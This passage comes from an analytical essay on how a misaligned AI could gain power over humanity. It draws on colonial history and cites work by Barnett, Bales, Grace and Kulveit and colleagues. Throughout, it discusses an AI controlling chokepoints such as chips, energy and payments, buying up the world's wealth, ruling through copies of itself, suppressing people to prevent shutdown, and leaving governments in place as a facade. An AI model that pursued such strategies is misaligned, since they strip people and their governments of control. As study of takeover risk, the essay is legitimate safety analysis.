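| Takeover and rule | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 90% | 90 |

The weaker AI does best by controlling flows and the stronger one by ruling, so an AI's restraint today would be poor evidence of what a more capable successor would do. But if controlling flows gave the AI 95 instead of 80, the stronger AI would get about 90.8 from it, slightly more than from ruling. The choice depends on how much ruling would add to what the AI could already get.

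### Would an AI trade with people?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks AI systems with values quite different from ours could still live with us peacefully. If they could own property and sell their work, they could earn what they wanted without the risk of a violent takeover. They would also have a reason to respect human property, because each generation of AI would expect newer systems to overtake it and would want the law to protect it when that happened. People could live off the capital they already owned.

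The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They think that without such rights, people and AI systems could each have reason to attack first. For example, suppose each side gets 3 points if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, but if only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

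If trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, mutual peace is worth 5 and a surprise attack only 4, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. The rights therefore help only if each side believes the other will respect them.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common argument that an advanced AI would not trade with people, just as people do not trade with ants. She argues that ants could do many things we would pay for. Her rough estimate is that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. We do not hire them because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas AI systems can already communicate with people.

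Being able to communicate makes trade possible, but it doesn't make trade the stronger side's best option. Critics point out that people can communicate with dogs to some extent, yet mostly own and breed them. Human history offers stronger examples. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and the rubber companies in the Congo could tell villagers exactly what they wanted but sent armed sentries to get it.

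People may also have little to offer. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably at some point be able to do everything people do, but argues that this could come well after they become powerful. Even then, because of comparative advantage, both sides can gain if people do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. This argument depends on people keeping the land and energy they live on.

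Suppose an AI gains 5 a day from a person's work after paying for it, but would gain 20 a day from the land and energy that support that person. Trading is better for the AI than leaving the person alone. Taking the land and energy is better still, unless doing so costs the AI more than 15 a day. Barnett answers that other AI systems would punish theft to protect the rule of law. That is plausible if many systems have similar strength, but much less so if one system, or a group acting together, can change the law or ignore it.

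### Reasons to control flows

An AI that openly claimed to rule would give people a clear target. Bales argues that people would probably respond to force by trying to shut the AI down, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several powerful AI systems were competing, people might also ally with some of them against the others. Bales compares the AI's situation with that of nations, which can often benefit from one another's labour more cheaply through trade than through war.

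Peaceful trade could still be unequal. Bales notes that critics have described the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road lending as ways of exercising power over other countries. An AI might use money and persuasion in the same way.

People also still do most of the physical work AI depends on, such as building chip factories, mining metals and repairing power lines. An AI that threw human societies into disorder could lose these supplies. Britain similarly needed a working government in Peking to honour the treaties between them.

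This dependence may not last. If machines take over more of the work, AI systems could need people much less in a power struggle that began some years from now.

An AI could gain control lawfully through ownership. If the law let it hold property, or if people held property on its behalf, it could buy power stations, data centres or a payment network. It could then charge for access or refuse it, as the Portuguese did with the *cartaz*. Human police and courts would protect these assets, largely at public expense. Owning them would not make the AI responsible for schools, pensions or famine relief.

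Barnett accepts that AI systems might lawfully acquire almost all the world's wealth. He considers this much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. Others might reasonably disagree, because people left with a tiny share of the wealth would depend on AI systems continuing to respect laws that people could no longer enforce.

### Reasons to rule

Governing could cost an AI much less than it cost Britain. In the 1930s, Nigeria had roughly one British administrator for every 50,000 people. At that ratio, governing a world of eight billion people would take about 160,000 administrators. Having one for every thousand people would take eight million. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how one person could have access to millions of superintelligent AI systems to help them seize power. An AI that could run that many copies of itself would have plenty of administrators.

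Using copies of an AI as administrators would lower the cost of direct rule but not eliminate it. The British in Nigeria relied on emirs and their staff, whom people already obeyed. An AI's software could not stop a riot or collect a harvest by itself, so the AI would need people willing to act for it or enough robots to replace them.

Automation could also free a dominant power from relying on the local intermediaries on whom Robinson thought empire depended. Forethought warns that a small group of people could seize power by using AI to develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might expose the plan. The same reasoning would apply to an AI acting for itself. Clerks and soldiers can refuse orders, demand better terms or change sides. A power that no longer needed them would lose one of the main reasons for letting local people govern.

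An AI's fear of people could matter more than the cost of governing them. Bales says an AI might want power over people to use their labour or to prevent them from threatening it. People who remained free could shut the AI down or build a rival to it. Security also motivated some annexations, though Bales does not make this comparison. Britain, for example, wanted to keep other powers away from the upper Nile after it had occupied Egypt.

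An AI might still be able to protect itself without governing. Bales suggests that it might only have to keep people away from a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. The most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, so controlling that supply might be enough at first. If people learned to build dangerous systems with ordinary computers, the AI would have to do much of the work of a police force, inspecting computers everywhere and punishing those who broke its rules.

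An AI's goals would affect how much control it sought. One with a small, short-term task would have little use for controlling civilisation. One that wanted as much as possible of something for as long as possible might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question which kind of goal future systems will have, and doubts that they will seek power without limit.

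### An AI that did not need people

Bales points out that the case for power over people depends on the AI being neither too weak to dominate them nor so strong that it has no reason to. A very strong AI may have little to gain from people's labour and little to fear from their anger. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and thinks it may not exist, because any AI able to dominate people might already be too capable to need them.

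An AI that had no use for people could still harm them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household earns 100 a month and spends 30 on food and energy. If demand from AI systems quadrupled their prices, the same purchases would cost 120, more than the household earns. This could happen even while the economy as a whole was growing quickly.

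An AI that wanted people's land rather than their trade would be closer to a settler than to a treaty-port merchant. European settlers often relied on colonial rule to get land, but an AI might get it through ordinary purchases, with human courts enforcing the contracts and human police carrying out the evictions. An AI with enough force might also drive people off the land without governing them.

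The choice between controlling flows and ruling directly therefore matters most while an AI still wants something from people. The imperial cases are a weaker guide to what happens once it no longer does, because even the harshest colonial companies needed people to collect rubber.

### Human governments that stay in office

People could also lose control without any AI seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Labour receives around 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI systems replaced most workers, companies that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. A government funded mostly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, though its offices and elections could carry on as before.

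The resource enclaves are a partial parallel, though Kulveit and colleagues do not base their argument on them. A government funded by payments from a foreign oil company depended less on its taxpayers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario leaves out resistance and conflict. He argues that people would notice the danger, form movements and demand laws, and that their expectations could change the course of AI development before the technology arrived. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that increases the danger but not feedback that would limit it.

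Imperial history partly supports him. Foreign control of Egypt's finances helped cause a revolt, and a boycott made the shah of Persia cancel the tobacco monopoly. But boycotts and strikes work only because companies need customers and workers. If AI systems came to need neither, people would lose two of the peaceful methods that worked against foreign companies. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while AI developers still depend on people's work, money and permission.

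An AI that controlled essential flows would have reason to leave human governments in place. If those governments were still in office some years after AI systems had become far more capable than people, this would not prove that the systems had been unable to take power or had chosen not to. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared".

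If governments stayed in office, that would be only weak evidence that AI systems were not in control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI systems control the decisions that matter. Suppose also that governments would stay in office in nine out of ten cases with such control, and in every case without it. Seeing governments in office would then lower that person's estimate only to about 18 per cent.

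Disputes would be more informative, as they were in Argentina and China. A government with real control could switch off an important AI system, move to another supplier or tax the system's owners heavily, even when this conflicted with the system's goals. If every attempt failed, or if ministers never tried because they expected the power supply or the banks to stop working, their legal authority would give them little actual control. A single retreat would not prove that they had lost control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence.

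People could still be in danger even if their government survived. Bengal still had a nawab during the famine of 1770, but the East India Company held most of the revenue that could have paid for relief. An AI that controlled energy or food supplies could likewise leave ministers responsible for people's welfare but without the means to provide it.
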